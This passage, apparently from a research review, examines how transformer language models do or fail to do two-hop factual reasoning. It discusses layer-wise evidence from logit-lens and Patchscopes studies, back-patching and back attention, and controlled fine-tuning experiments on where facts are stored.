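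Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the final token and found that evidence for the bridge peaked at layers 15 to 17 and evidence for the answer at layers 21 to 24. The early peak did not appear when the prompt named the second hop's subject outright. They rescaled each token's probability to run from 0 to 1 across the layers, so the curves show at which layer a token peaks but not how probable it is. In Liu and colleagues' Patchscopes readings of the same model, however, the bridge and the answer first appear at the final token within about a layer of each other, and which comes first depends on the filter.

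Zhang and colleagues then tried to erase the bridge from the final token. With $h$ for the vector at one layer and $W_U$ for the output matrix, they took the scores $W_U h$, set the scores of the bridge's tokens to the lowest value, and called the result $s^*$. They solved for the change in the vector that best reproduces these scores,

$$\Delta h = \arg\min_{\Delta h} \left\| W_U (h + \Delta h) - s^* \right\|^2$$

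and let the model run on from $h + \Delta h$. Erasing the bridge at layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the answer, and erasing an unrelated token had no significant effect.

The change can't be perfectly selective because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the vector has numbers, so pushing down "Spain" may also push down "Madrid" a little. But when a single-hop prompt named Spain, the same erasure at the final token left the answer largely unaffected. If the erasure were simply deleting Madrid, it should have disrupted that answer too. This test is the best evidence for late lookup in the group, because removing the bridge from the final token's vector matters only if the bridge is there and in use.

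Their follow-up on MLPs is less convincing. They edited an MLP's output in the same way and found that the answer's probability fell at layers 17 to 21. But they read that probability from the same output they had edited, so the drop could simply reflect overlap between the directions for a country and its capital. The result doesn't show that an MLP takes Spain as input and returns Madrid.

IFMET, the editing method built on these findings, adds a second edit in deeper layers, using a two-hop prompt that ends in the edited fact. On one set of questions, it raised multi-hop accuracy from 15.9% with PMET to 28.4%. Using the two-hop prompts to edit shallow layers gave 15.1%, and using ordinary single-hop prompts to edit deep layers gave 17.7%. So both the deep layers and the form in which the subject reaches them matter. But the shallow and deep layers don't have fully separate roles. Deep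 edits with two-hop prompts, without any shallow edit, also gave the model the new answer to 66.6% of the single-hop questions. Earlier work had already shown that an edit can work at a place where the model never stored the original fact.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, describe what a lookup could consist of at the level of single neurons. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum over its neurons,

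$$F = \sum_k m_k\, v_k, \qquad m_k = \sigma(u_k \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $u_k$ is the pattern that neuron $k$ responds to, $v_k$ is what it adds, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. They distinguish value neurons, whose output directly raises the probability of the answer, from query neurons, whose output matches the pattern $u_k$ of a later neuron and so switches it on. On their account the bridge works through query neurons. In the running example, a middle-layer neuron would add something that stands for Stevie Wonder, and this would activate a later neuron that adds "Lula".

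Their editing method changes both kinds of neuron. They report that it beats PMET on multi-hop accuracy by 9.44% on GPT-J and by 37.46% on the newer Qwen3-8B. Leaving out the layers with value neurons lowered accuracy by 40.45%, and leaving out those with query neurons lowered it by 16.51%. The second result supports the idea that something upstream has to trigger the retrieval. Their list of layers is less dependable. They ranked the layers by effect on single-hop questions, so the ranking covers facts about named entities. For languages and for sports teams, the list also gives the same nine layers in the same order for attention and for MLPs, which looks like a copying error. In GPT-J, they find value neurons most densely in the middle-to-deep layers, with few in the deepest.

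Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, traced 100 two-hop questions through GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and scored each connection between components by how much it contributed to the output. MLPs dominated layers 0 to 10, a separate group of MLPs stood out around layers 17 to 22, and both attention heads and MLPs were active in layers 29 to 35. In one question they examined closely, about the language of the developer of the game Crysis 2, many mid-to-late components were active that stayed inactive when the prompt named the developer, Crytek.

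Zhao and colleagues also intervened on individual attention heads. Heads that mainly affected the bridge tended to be in earlier layers than heads that mainly affected the answer, and many heads affected both. If the model only looked up the bridge's attributes late, MLPs would supply the answer after the bridge arrives, and the heads that mainly affected the answer would have no obvious role. These heads suggest that attention moves at least some of the retrieved information, as it does for single facts.

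The evidence for GPT-J favors late lookup. The bridge affects the answer from the final token, and edits to shallow layers don't reach the second hop. Results for GPT-2 Large point to the same depth, but its layer scores don't distinguish between token positions. Both are small models, from 2019 and 2021, and the shares in Biran and colleagues' table vary too much between models to generalize from GPT-J to the rest.

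### One vector for two entities

Early loading also has the problem that a single vector doesn't record which attribute belongs to which entity. This does little harm in the running example, since a song has no mother and the only mother in the vector is Wonder's, but it matters when both entities have the attribute.

As an illustration, take "The birthplace of the mother of Stevie Wonder is". The head entity is now Wonder, the bridge is his mother Lula Hardaway, and the answer is Alabama, where she was born. Wonder was born in Michigan. Suppose the layers add her attributes to the vector at "Wonder", which already has his. Leaving out everything else, the result is

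$$x = v_{\text{Wonder}} + v_{\text{Michigan}} + v_{\text{Lula}} + v_{\text{Alabama}}$$

An attention head that retrieves birthplaces has two to attend to, Wonder's and the bridge's. Wonder's, Michigan, probably gets more weight because the prompt names him and the early layers load his facts first. If the model makes a mistake, that is the answer to expect.

Wattenberg and Viégas survey ways in which a network could keep such pairs together. One of them multiplies the vectors and adds the products,

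$$r = v_{\text{Michigan}} v_{\text{Wonder}}^{\top} + v_{\text{Alabama}} v_{\text{Lula}}^{\top}$$

Multiplying $r$ by $v_{\text{Lula}}$ gives a multiple of $v_{\text{Alabama}}$, and the Michigan term nearly vanishes if the vectors for Wonder and Lula are close to perpendicular. But $r$ is a square matrix, with 2.56 million entries for vectors of 1,600 numbers, so a network would have to compress it, which would introduce errors. Evidence that trained networks do anything like this is mixed. The slot scheme $Ax + By$ fits a transformer more naturally, but it has twice as many directions to keep apart, which makes each one noisier to read.

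Wattenberg and Viégas also describe matching tags, where two tokens that belong together carry similar vectors in some small part of the residual stream. Tags work between tokens, so they don't apply to a bridge that has no token of its own. They present all this as conjecture about idealised networks.

Late lookup largely avoids the problem, because the final token needs only Lula's identity and the word "birthplace". It does depend on attention copying the bridge to that token without the head entity's facts, and Liu and colleagues' readings suggest that this happens. At the final token of two-hop questions, the bridge was often readable but the head entity rarely was. In Llama 3 8B, the head entity first appeared there at layer 29 of 32 on average.

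*Back Attention* (2025) considers this mix-up in prompts of the form "e1's r1's r2 is", such as "Stevie Wonder's mother's birthplace is". It first applies logit flow, a method that scores how much individual neurons at each position contribute to the prediction, to 889 two-hop queries that the model answered correctly. Attention neurons at the relation words contributed much less than in single-hop queries. This led to the hypothesis that the right answer competes with two wrong ones, the bridge (here Lula) and the head entity's own value for the second relation (here Michigan).

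The paper then compares the right answer's rank with those of these two competitors, and it attributes the lower accuracy on two-hop questions to the model predicting the bridge. A model that answers Lula has stopped one hop short. Early loading would instead cause the model to confuse two people's facts and answer Michigan.

*Back Attention* uses the layers involved in single-hop recall to explain why models wrongly predict the bridge. Layers 7 to 20 turn an entity into its features, and layers 20 to 31 combine those features with a relation to give the next entity. The bridge therefore emerges in the upper layers, at the word "mother". When attention copies that upper-layer information to the final token, it raises the probability of the bridge itself. On this account, the bridge's attributes are never loaded because the layers that would load them have already run. The paper's repair,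 back attention, is based on this ordering.

Possessive prompts are also unlikely to make a model confuse the two people. In "Stevie Wonder's mother's birthplace is", the description ends at "mother", one step after the name, so Lula has her own position, and her attributes could collect there without mixing with Wonder's. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds something similar in a model trained on two-hop facts, where the bridge is readable at the first relation's token by layer 5. In "The birthplace of the mother of Stevie Wonder is", the description ends on the name itself, so both people have to share its last token. If early loading happens, wrong answers like Michigan should be more common in that word order than in the possessive one.

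## The view that the second hop starts too late

A transformer runs each of its layers only once, and Biran and colleagues argue that this could explain why a model fails a two-hop query when it knows both facts. They treat both hops as the same operation, a lookup that takes an entity and a relation and returns another entity. The model can't reuse the same layers for the second lookup. The layers that got from "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder have already run by the time the model has identified him, so later layers have to look up his mother.

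Whether the model can recall Wonder's mother after identifying him as the singer depends on which layers store that fact. Suppose the weights linking Wonder to Lula are in layers 8 to 14 of a 32-layer model. If the prompt names Wonder, those layers can retrieve the link. In the two-hop prompt, they can still retrieve it if the model identifies him by layer 6, but not if his identity first appears at layer 16. The model would then get the question wrong despite having learned both facts. Biran and colleagues describe variants of this problem, in which the model runs out of layers or sends information to the final token before it has finished identifying the bridge.

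The argument assumes that the upper layers lack many of the facts that the lower layers hold. *Back Attention* disputes this, citing earlier studies that found factual knowledge in upper attention and MLP layers as well. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) make a rough estimate by assuming instead that facts are spread evenly over the layers. Two randomly chosen facts would then be in the right order half the time. If order were the only obstacle, a model that had stored both facts should answer about half of its two-hop questions correctly, and more if it had stored some facts in several places.

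### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues reasoned that if the second hop fails because the useful layers have gone by, it should help to send the vector through those layers again. They call the procedure back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the vector at one position after a source layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, and at the same position replace the vector after an earlier target layer, say layer 8, with the saved one.
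3. Let the model continue from there and generate its answer, always choosing the most likely next token.

The operation is $x_i^{\ell_t} \leftarrow x_i^{\ell_s}$ with $\ell_t < \ell_s$. Layers 9 to 20 now process a vector that has already been through them. If that vector encoded Stevie Wonder at layer 20, layers 9 to 14 can look up his mother, much as they would if the prompt had named him. The method needs no new weights or training, and unlike earlier repairs, which inserted the bridge by hand, it doesn't require the researcher to know the bridge in advance.

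They tried this separately at the end of the description and at the final token. The table shows the share of failed queries for which at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. In all of these queries, the model answers each hop correctly when asked separately. The number of possible pairs depends on the number of layers.

| Model | Failed queries | Possible layer pairs | Rescued, end of description | Rescued, final token |
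|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 630 | 63% | 62% |

In all four LLaMA models, the final token gave a higher rescue rate than the end of the description, and Biran and colleagues suggest that failures in these models may mostly arise at the last position. Converted back into queries, though, the margins are small, at 3 in LLaMA 3 70B, 5 in LLaMA 2 7B, 15 in LLaMA 2 13B and 31 in LLaMA 3 8B. In both Pythia models, the end of the description did better.

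The layers where patching worked also differed by position. In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at the end of the description came mostly from lower source layers, where the first hop takes place. At the final token, they came mostly from upper source layers and went into low target layers. The final-token pattern fits the view that the second hop starts too late, since a vector from an upper layer benefits from another pass through the early layers. It is less clear that lateness explains the pattern at the end of the description. A vector copied from a low layer to a slightly lower one passes through only a few extra layers, and Biran and colleagues interpret the improvement as a better chance of completing the first hop.

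### How much a working pair of layers proves

A query counts as rescued if any pair of layers works, and the researchers choose that pair knowing the answer. In a 32-layer model, each failed query gets 496 attempts at each position. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer, 496 attempts would rescue 39% of failed queries by luck. The attempts aren't independent, because neighbouring pairs give similar results, and nobody knows the true chance. But the rescue rate can be high even if the average effect per pair is very small.

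For the same reason, we learn little from the 100% rate for queries the model already answered correctly. It means that, for each query, at least one pair left the right answer in place, and copying a vector down one layer often does that. A particular pair might fix some wrong answers but make many more right answers wrong.

Three controls would help:

- **Held-out layers.** Choose the best pair on half of the queries, then measure both its rescues and its damage on the other half.
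- **Wrong targets.** Count how often some pair makes the model produce a particular wrong answer of the right type. For "mother of the singer" this should be rare, because there are so many possible names. For queries whose answer is a country, it might be common.
- **Borrowed vectors.** Insert the vector from "The mother of the singer of 'Thriller' is" into the "Superstition" prompt. If back-patching gives the bridge a second lookup, the model should now tend to name Michael Jackson's mother. If it still answers "Lula" as often as before, the patch helped by disturbing the computation, whatever it contained.

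*Auto-Patching* (2025) comes closer to the held-out test because it measures accuracy for fixed settings. With the source five layers above the target, patching worked best when the source was around layers 10 to 12, and accuracy fell for later sources. Increasing the distance between the two layers helped at first. The paper argues that later vectors are too specialised for next-token prediction to carry over what the first hop found. The drop in accuracy for later sources fits poorly with a simple version of the lateness argument, in which vectors from the latest layers should gain most from being sent back. It is closer to what Biran and colleagues saw at the end of the description than to what they saw at the final token.

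Genuine rescues can also be explained without anything arriving late. Liu and colleagues think that a model recalls many related entities at once, with different strengths, and then selects among them. On this account, back-patching strengthens recall that was too weak in the shallow layers, which makes the answer more likely to be selected.

Biran and colleagues' Patchscopes readings are consistent with this possibility. In many failed queries, the correct answer was readable at the final token even though the model gave a different one. In each model, the share of such queries is within ten percentage points of the share that back-patching rescued at the same position. If these are largely the same queries, the network may often have found the answer and then ranked a competing one higher. But Patchscopes can insert a vector from a high layer into a low layer of another prompt, which gives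 it extra layers, as back-patching does. Patchscopes may therefore have completed a lookup that the original run left unfinished. The published totals can't distinguish these cases, but a query-by-query comparison would be a first step.

### Does the bridge appear later when the model fails?

If lateness causes failures, the bridge should appear at higher layers in failed queries than in correct ones. The next table gives the mean layer at which each stage is first detected, with correct queries first and failed ones second.

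| Model | Bridge, end of description | First sign of transfer to final token | Answer, final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

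At the end of the description, the bridge appeared on average in a later layer in failed queries than in successful ones in four of the six models. The difference was three layers in LLaMA 3 8B, about two in LLaMA 3 70B, and 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared earlier in failed queries, by 0.3 and 0.5 layers. Biran and colleagues report these means without a measure of spread, and we have already seen that chance matches in early layers can shift them by more than a layer.

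The averages also leave out every query in which Patchscopes never found the bridge, so a failed query with no readable bridge doesn't count as late. The mix of entities may differ between the correct and failed sets. If countries appear earlier than people, a different proportion of countries would produce a gap between the sets unrelated to failure.

The second column looks like better evidence for the variant in which information leaves too soon. In LLaMA 3 8B's failed queries, the first sign of transfer came at layer 7.5 and the bridge at layer 11.9, whereas in correct queries the bridge came first. Signs of transfer came earlier in failed queries in five of the six models. However, the knockout test was easier to pass for failed queries, because any change in the generated text counted. An easier test tends to succeed at an earlier layer, which could explain the whole difference.

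A three-layer delay also matters only if the second fact sits in exactly those three layers. When the bridge appears at layer 12 of LLaMA 3 8B, 20 layers still remain. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) shows how many layers can remain in an easy case. It tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, could name the capital of the country that a given city is in, using 1,038 cities in 25 countries. To test for the bridge, it averaged the vectors of cities in each country and assigned each held-out city to the country with the nearest average. At the city's own token, this method identified the correct country for 94% to 96% of cities from layer 8 onwards, compared with 54% at layer 4. At the final token, it was correct for 81% at layer 8 and at least 92% from layer 12.

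The second hop finished between layers 20 and 24, at least eight layers after the bridge became available at the final token, so the upper layers could supply the capital. The study kept only cities for which the model got both the country and the two-hop question right, so its sample contains no failed queries. Capitals are also among the best-known facts. Lateness might still matter for a question such as who the mother of a song's singer is, but only if the bridge appeared much later than it did here, or the second fact were in much lower layers.

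### Where a new fact must be stored

A more direct test of the argument is to control which layers store a fact and see whether the fact can serve as a first or a second hop. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, did this mainly with OLMo-7B, an open 32-layer model. They taught it invented facts about 20 people and 20 cities by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on a small set of examples.

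In one dataset, the new fact is the first hop. The model learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and has to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese", which relies on a fact about Tokyo that it learned earlier. In the other dataset, the new fact is the second hop. The model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

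Their framework divides the network's components into groups. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the prompt into a suitable query for that fact, and downstream components convert the result into the answer. They call the three groups together extractive structures. To find out whether a component $C$ is informative, they ask how much the answer improves when only that component receives its fine-tuned weights:

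$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

$R$ is the log probability of the right answer under the original weights, and $W_C$ and $W'_C$ are the component's weights before and after fine-tuning. In practice, this score is approximated linearly, because testing every component separately would take too long.

When the new fact was the first hop, the high scores were in early and middle MLPs at the person's name. When it was the second hop, they were in late MLPs at the final token, with some in late attention heads. This matches the two-stage account of how a model answers a two-hop query. Feng and colleagues then tested this account by freezing some layers during fine-tuning, so that the model had to store the fact in others. The table gives the mean rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 is best and about 9.5 is chance.

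| Layers held fixed | New fact used as first hop | New fact used as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All 32 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model still learned the facts themselves perfectly. A fact stored only in the last eight layers was nearly useless as a first hop, but it worked better as a second hop than a fact the model could store in any layer. A fact stored only in the first 24 layers showed the opposite pattern.

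The strongest evidence that storage depth can make a known fact unusable comes from a variant of the experiment in which Feng and colleagues fine-tuned all layers, then restored the last eight to their original weights. The model could still name the new mayor when asked directly, with a mean rank of 0.10, but the rank for two-hop questions worsened from 1.80 to 6.30. A model in this state knows both facts but cannot combine them, as in the compositionality gap. The edits to GPT-J described earlier are also consistent with this, since changes to shallow layers affected first hops but almost never second hops.

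But the first row of the table is evidence against this view. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all layers at once, and the new facts then worked fairly well as second hops. Restoring the first 24 layers damaged direct recall more than restoring the last eight, so the model had stored more in the lower layers but also kept a usable copy higher up. If ordinary pretraining does the same, many facts should have a late copy, and a late second hop alone would not explain why a model fails on them. The lateness argument then applies best to facts the model learned weakly or saw in only one kind of context.

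The results are also fragile. With a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.000003, the model still learned the facts but did clearly worse on the two-hop questions. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same broad pattern more weakly, and did worse when the new fact was the second hop. Ranking an answer among 20 options is easier than producing it.

Feng and colleagues also studied how a model acquires the components that use a stored fact. They assigned each city an animal at random and invented two relations, one linking a person to a city and the other linking that person to the city's animal. A model trained on the person-city links first and the person-animal links second could later infer the animal for new people. A model trained in the reverse order did much worse, although it learned the training examples equally well. They propose that a model learns to extract a fact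 when it is trained on a consequence of something it has already learned.

In a further experiment, they added the weight changes from the phase in which the model learned about animals to a copy that had learned different pairings of people and cities. The mean rank of the correct animal under the new pairings improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Weight changes from a model trained only on the animals gave a mean rank of 8.38. The first set of weight changes therefore contained something like a general second hop from cities to animals, along with some memorised answers. If large models learn this way, the layers available for the second hop depend partly on the content and order of the training text, and not only on the transformer architecture.

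### Forcing the right order

Balesni and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct store the first fact of each chain in earlier layers than the second. They invented people, their spouses and the spouses' birth cities, then trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts. A third stage trained all layers on examples of two-hop questions, and they ran the whole cycle twice. If storage order were the problem, this should have let the model answer new two-hop questions about the facts it had learned. But without chain of thought, it stayed close to chance, and its test loss (the measure of error that training reduces) improved only slightly.

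This is strong evidence that order isn't the only obstacle when both facts are invented, since even facts spread at random over the layers should have given about 50%. It is a weaker test of the lateness argument, because Feng and colleagues found that in OLMo-7B, which also has 32 layers, facts confined to the first 24 were poor second hops. Balesni and colleagues put their second facts in layers 12 to 24, almost entirely inside that range. Llama 3 may store facts differently, but a version of the experiment that trained the second facts in layers 24 to 31 would be more convincing. The staged training also lowered accuracy on the single-hop questions and on two-hop questions with chain of thought, so the model had learned the facts themselves less well.

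### Back attention as a repair

*Back Attention* accepts part of the lateness argument and proposes a fix based on it. In its possessive prompts, such as "Stevie Wonder's mother's birthplace is", the bridge forms only after the name, in the upper layers. Lateness is a more plausible problem with these prompts than with those Biran and colleagues used, where the relation comes first and the bridge is often readable by layer 9.

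The paper examined 568 queries in which all three entities were people. LLaMA 2 7B gave the right answer for 52.3% and named the bridge for 42.4%, an example of the competition between answers described earlier. When it named the bridge, the final token drew on the vector at the first relation word at around layer 28, which left only layers 28 to 31 for the second hop. Those layers raised the probability of the right answer, but they raised the bridge's probability more. This suggests that a late second hop still takes place, but raises the right answer's probability too little to overtake the bridge's.

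In ordinary attention, a position at layer $\ell$ reads vectors from layer $\ell - 1$, both its own and those of earlier positions:

$$\alpha_{p} = \text{softmax}\left(W^q x_i^{\ell-1} \cdot W^k x_p^{\ell-1}\right)$$

The weight $\alpha_p$ determines how much position $i$ takes from position $p$, and $W^q$ and $W^k$ are learned matrices. Back attention lets a lower layer read vectors from a higher layer at other positions. In the example, a low layer at a later position could read the upper-layer vector at "mother", which holds Lula. The layers above it can then add her attributes and select her birthplace. Part of the network has to run again because the higher vectors must be computed before a lower layer can read them.

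Back-patching and back attention both send late information to early layers, but they differ in how they do it. Back-patching copies a whole vector to the same position, with layers that a researcher picks by hand. Back attention moves information between positions and learns what to read. This removes the problem of choosing layers with the answer in view, which Biran and colleagues named as the obstacle to using back-patching in practice. (They also say that chain of thought would be far more effective if performance were the only aim.)

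On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer trained from scratch with back attention matched the accuracy of a two-layer transformer. For existing models, the February 2025 preprint reports that back attention raised accuracy on five reasoning datasets in four models, and the version published that November reports gains in five models. The arithmetic result shows that back attention can replace an extra layer, at least in a tiny network, but not that missing depth causes failures in factual queries. In the large models, back attention adds new trained weights as well as another pass, and either could help for reasons other than the second hop starting too late. A fair control would add the same number of weights, train them on the same data, and let them read only from the usual layer.

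Looped transformers pass their vectors through the same layers several times, so the second pass is built into the architecture. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies two-hop questions that these models get wrong on an early loop and right on a later one.

### What deeper models should do

If failures depend on how many layers remain after the first hop, deeper models should fail less often. In queries answered correctly, an average of about 23 layers remain after the bridge first becomes readable in LLaMA 3 8B, and about 53 remain in the 70B model. Although 53 layers should be enough for the second hop, back-patching corrected a larger share of the 70B model's failures than of the 8B model's. This comparison is skewed because the 80-layer 70B model has more than six times as many layer pairs to try as the 32-layer 8B model.

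The argument can be saved by stating it in proportions of model depth. The first hop took up 28% of the smaller model's layers and 34% of the larger one's, so the deeper model didn't finish the first hop relatively sooner. If the deeper model also spreads its facts over proportionally more layers, the bridge entity is just as likely as in a shallow model to be resolved too late to retrieve the second fact. We would then expect second-hop results like those of Yang and colleagues, which stayed flat from 32 to 80 layers. Extra depth would help only if training also put copies of the second facts in the added layers, or if the first hop finished within a fixed number of layers.

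These two versions predict different results for models that share training data and differ only in depth. LLaMA 3 8B and 70B don't meet that condition because they also differ in width, which affects how many facts they can store. A more informative experiment would be to train models of several depths on the same facts, test each only on queries for which it can recall both hops separately, and check whether failures become less common with depth and occur mainly on queries where the bridge appears above the layers that hold the second fact.

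## The view that later layers cannot use the bridge in the form it takes

Even when the bridge appears early and a later layer stores the right fact about it, the second hop can fail if that layer doesn't respond to the bridge in the form the first hop produces. In training, a network has to predict Stevie Wonder's name in "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder", but in "The mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula" it has to read his name and predict something else. The vector that leads the model to predict "Stevie Wonder" is the entity's output form, and the vector that builds up when the prompt contains his name is its input form. The training objective scores only the predictions, so a network can do both tasks perfectly even if the two vectors have nothing in common.

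Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, argue that a model cannot automatically equate an entity's input and output forms. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, make the same point about synthetic training data, where a model can fit each hop with separate features. For example, training may have shaped the pattern $u_k$ of the neuron that adds "Lula" to match the input form of Wonder. If the first hop produces the output form, $u_k \cdot x$ may be close to zero, in which case the neuron stays off.

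This could explain why Balesni and colleagues got almost no benefit from storing the first fact of each chain in earlier layers than the second. They taught the second facts with questions that name the person, such as "In which city was Hay born?" The layers that stored those facts may have learned to respond to a name in the prompt, and little in that training would have taught them to respond to Hay as the unwritten answer to "Who is Russ married to?"

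### Facts taught from scratch

Nobody knows exactly which facts appeared together in a large model's pretraining data, so researchers have tested this idea on small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts. *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2024), by Boshi Wang and colleagues, began this line of work. Grokking means that a model fits its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only after much more training. Their models learned to chain facts through grokking, but only if the training set contained enough two-hop examples for each single fact, and they failed to chain facts that no two-hop training example had used.

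*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* builds its data in the same way. There are 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a meaningless token. Every entity has 20 relations, each pointing to a random entity, which makes 40,000 facts. A random 95% of the facts can appear in two-hop training examples (the I facts, for "in-distribution"). The other 5% appear in training only on their own (the O facts, for "out-of-distribution"). The training set contains all 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop examples built from I facts, or 7.2 for every I fact. The model is an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer.

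Suppose the model learns four facts about Stevie Wonder. The I facts are that he is the singer of "Superstition" and that his mother is Lula. The O facts are that he is the singer of "Sir Duke" and that his birthplace is Michigan. In each test set's name, the first letter refers to the first hop and the second letter to the second hop.

| Test set | Query | Answer | Result of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
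| II | "Superstition", singer, mother | Lula | perfect |
| OI | "Sir Duke", singer, mother | Lula | over 80% |
| IO | "Superstition", singer, birthplace | Michigan | near zero |
| OO | "Sir Duke", singer, birthplace | Michigan | near zero |

None of the test queries appeared in training. The model fitted its training examples quickly, then became accurate on II queries and much later on OI queries. Accuracy on IO and OO queries never rose, although the model had learned every fact they required.

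In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) saw the same sequence in the same kind of data and ran a sharper test of the second hop. They removed all two-hop training examples that used certain I facts as the second hop, but still taught those facts singly and as first hops. The model then failed every type of II query that needed one of those facts as its second hop, and its accuracy on other queries didn't change. Facts that appeared more often as second hops in training also became usable earlier. So a model trained this way learns each fact separately for each role. It can recall that Wonder was born in Michigan when his name is in the prompt, but fail to recall it when it has inferred Wonder from the first hop.

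### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

The failure on IO queries is the most informative, because the first hop in "Superstition, singer, birthplace" is the same as in an II query that the model answers correctly. The two prompts are identical through the word "singer", so the vector at that word is also identical, and the failure must occur in the second hop.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the bridge is readable at the first relation's token by layer 5. From layer 6, the logit lens shows the answer rising at the second relation's token. So the second hop happens in layers 6 to 8, where the model has to combine the vector for Wonder at "singer" with the relation "birthplace".

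Training never teaches those layers to do that step on an O fact. When the model learns "Wonder, birthplace, Michigan" as a single fact, the prompt names Wonder, so the lower layers can look up his birthplace directly. By layer 5 the vector at "birthplace" already represents Michigan, and layers 6 to 8 only have to turn it into a prediction. Two-hop training examples teach the upper layers to look up facts from the output form of a bridge, but only the facts that appear as second hops in those examples.

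The study tested this with a linear map. For single facts, it fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the final vector at the relation's token from the vector at an earlier layer,

$$h^{L}_{r} \approx W h^{\ell}_{r}$$

and measured the fit on facts it had not used to find $W$. From layer 5 onwards the fit was nearly perfect, which is what we would expect if the upper layers merely translate a finished answer into the output format. For two-hop queries, the fit from layer 5 was clearly worse and improved over the following layers. That is consistent with a lookup still in progress, though a poor linear fit shows only that the computation is more complicated.

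An attention knockout gives more direct evidence. In single-fact prompts, stopping the relation's token from attending to the entity's token in layers 6 to 8 made little difference. In two-hop prompts, stopping the second relation's token from attending to the first relation's token in the same layers cut accuracy to nearly zero, while doing so in the lower layers had almost no effect. So the upper layers need the bridge in two-hop prompts, even though they don't need to attend to the entity in single-fact prompts.

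On this account, the upper layers may lack the O fact altogether, as in the lateness argument, or they may contain it in a form that the bridge's vector doesn't trigger. The knockout and the linear map point mainly to the first obstacle, since they suggest that single-fact training leaves little in layers 6 to 8 that could be triggered. The evidence for the second is that the bridge's vector at layer 5 of a two-hop query was nearly perpendicular to its vector at layer 1 of a prompt that names it (cosine similarity −0.003). Sending the layer 5 vector back to the lower layers would probably not help, because it would not resemble the vector that the name produces there.

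### When vectors for the same entity come together

The later layers can use the bridge only if its vector is roughly the same whichever head entity led to it. For example, the model can reach Stevie Wonder from "Superstition" or from "Sir Duke", and a lookup learned with one song works with the other only if both songs produce similar vectors for him.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this by patching. In a two-hop training query, it replaced the bridge's vector at layer 5 with the vector for the same entity from a single fact with a different head entity. If the model still answered correctly, the two vectors were interchangeable. The study also replaced the second relation with one from another query, so that the right answer could not be left over from lower layers. Replacing the bridge's vector with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirms that the model was using it.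 Early in training, most swaps failed. Swaps between I facts began to work at about the time accuracy on II queries rose, and swaps that brought in a vector from an O fact began to work later, as accuracy on OI queries rose.

In a stricter version of this test, Ye and colleagues moved the vector for one query's bridge into a query about a different bridge. They counted a success only if the model applied the second query's final relation to the first query's bridge. In the running example, moving Wonder's vector into "'Thriller', singer, mother" should make the model answer "Lula". This worked mainly at the first relation's token in the middle layers, and almost never before the model had begun to generalise.

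They also measured how tightly the vectors cluster. For each bridge entity $e$, let $c_e$ be the average of its layer-5 vectors from I facts. Their first score is the average similarity of those same vectors to $c_e$, and their second is the average similarity of the vectors from O facts to the same centre:

$$\text{cohesion}(e) = \frac{1}{|I_e|}\sum_{h \in I_e} \cos(h, c_e), \qquad \text{alignment}(e) = \frac{1}{|O_e|}\sum_{h \in O_e} \cos(h, c_e)$$

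Cohesion rose with accuracy on II queries, and alignment rose later with accuracy on OI queries.

Whether the bridge can be decoded is a poor guide to whether the model can use it. In the memorisation phase, before the model could answer new two-hop queries, the logit lens decoded the bridge from 92.1% of the vectors that came from I facts. In another run, Ye and colleagues removed all single I facts from training and kept the two-hop examples. The model could at first name the bridge when asked for it directly, although it had never been taught that fact on its own. It then lost this ability while its accuracy on II queries kept rising. The bridge had moved into a form that served the second hop but no longer corresponded to a word. Someone using the logit lens would wrongly conclude that this model skips the bridge, so the bridge may also have been present in some of the queries where Biran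 and colleagues found none.

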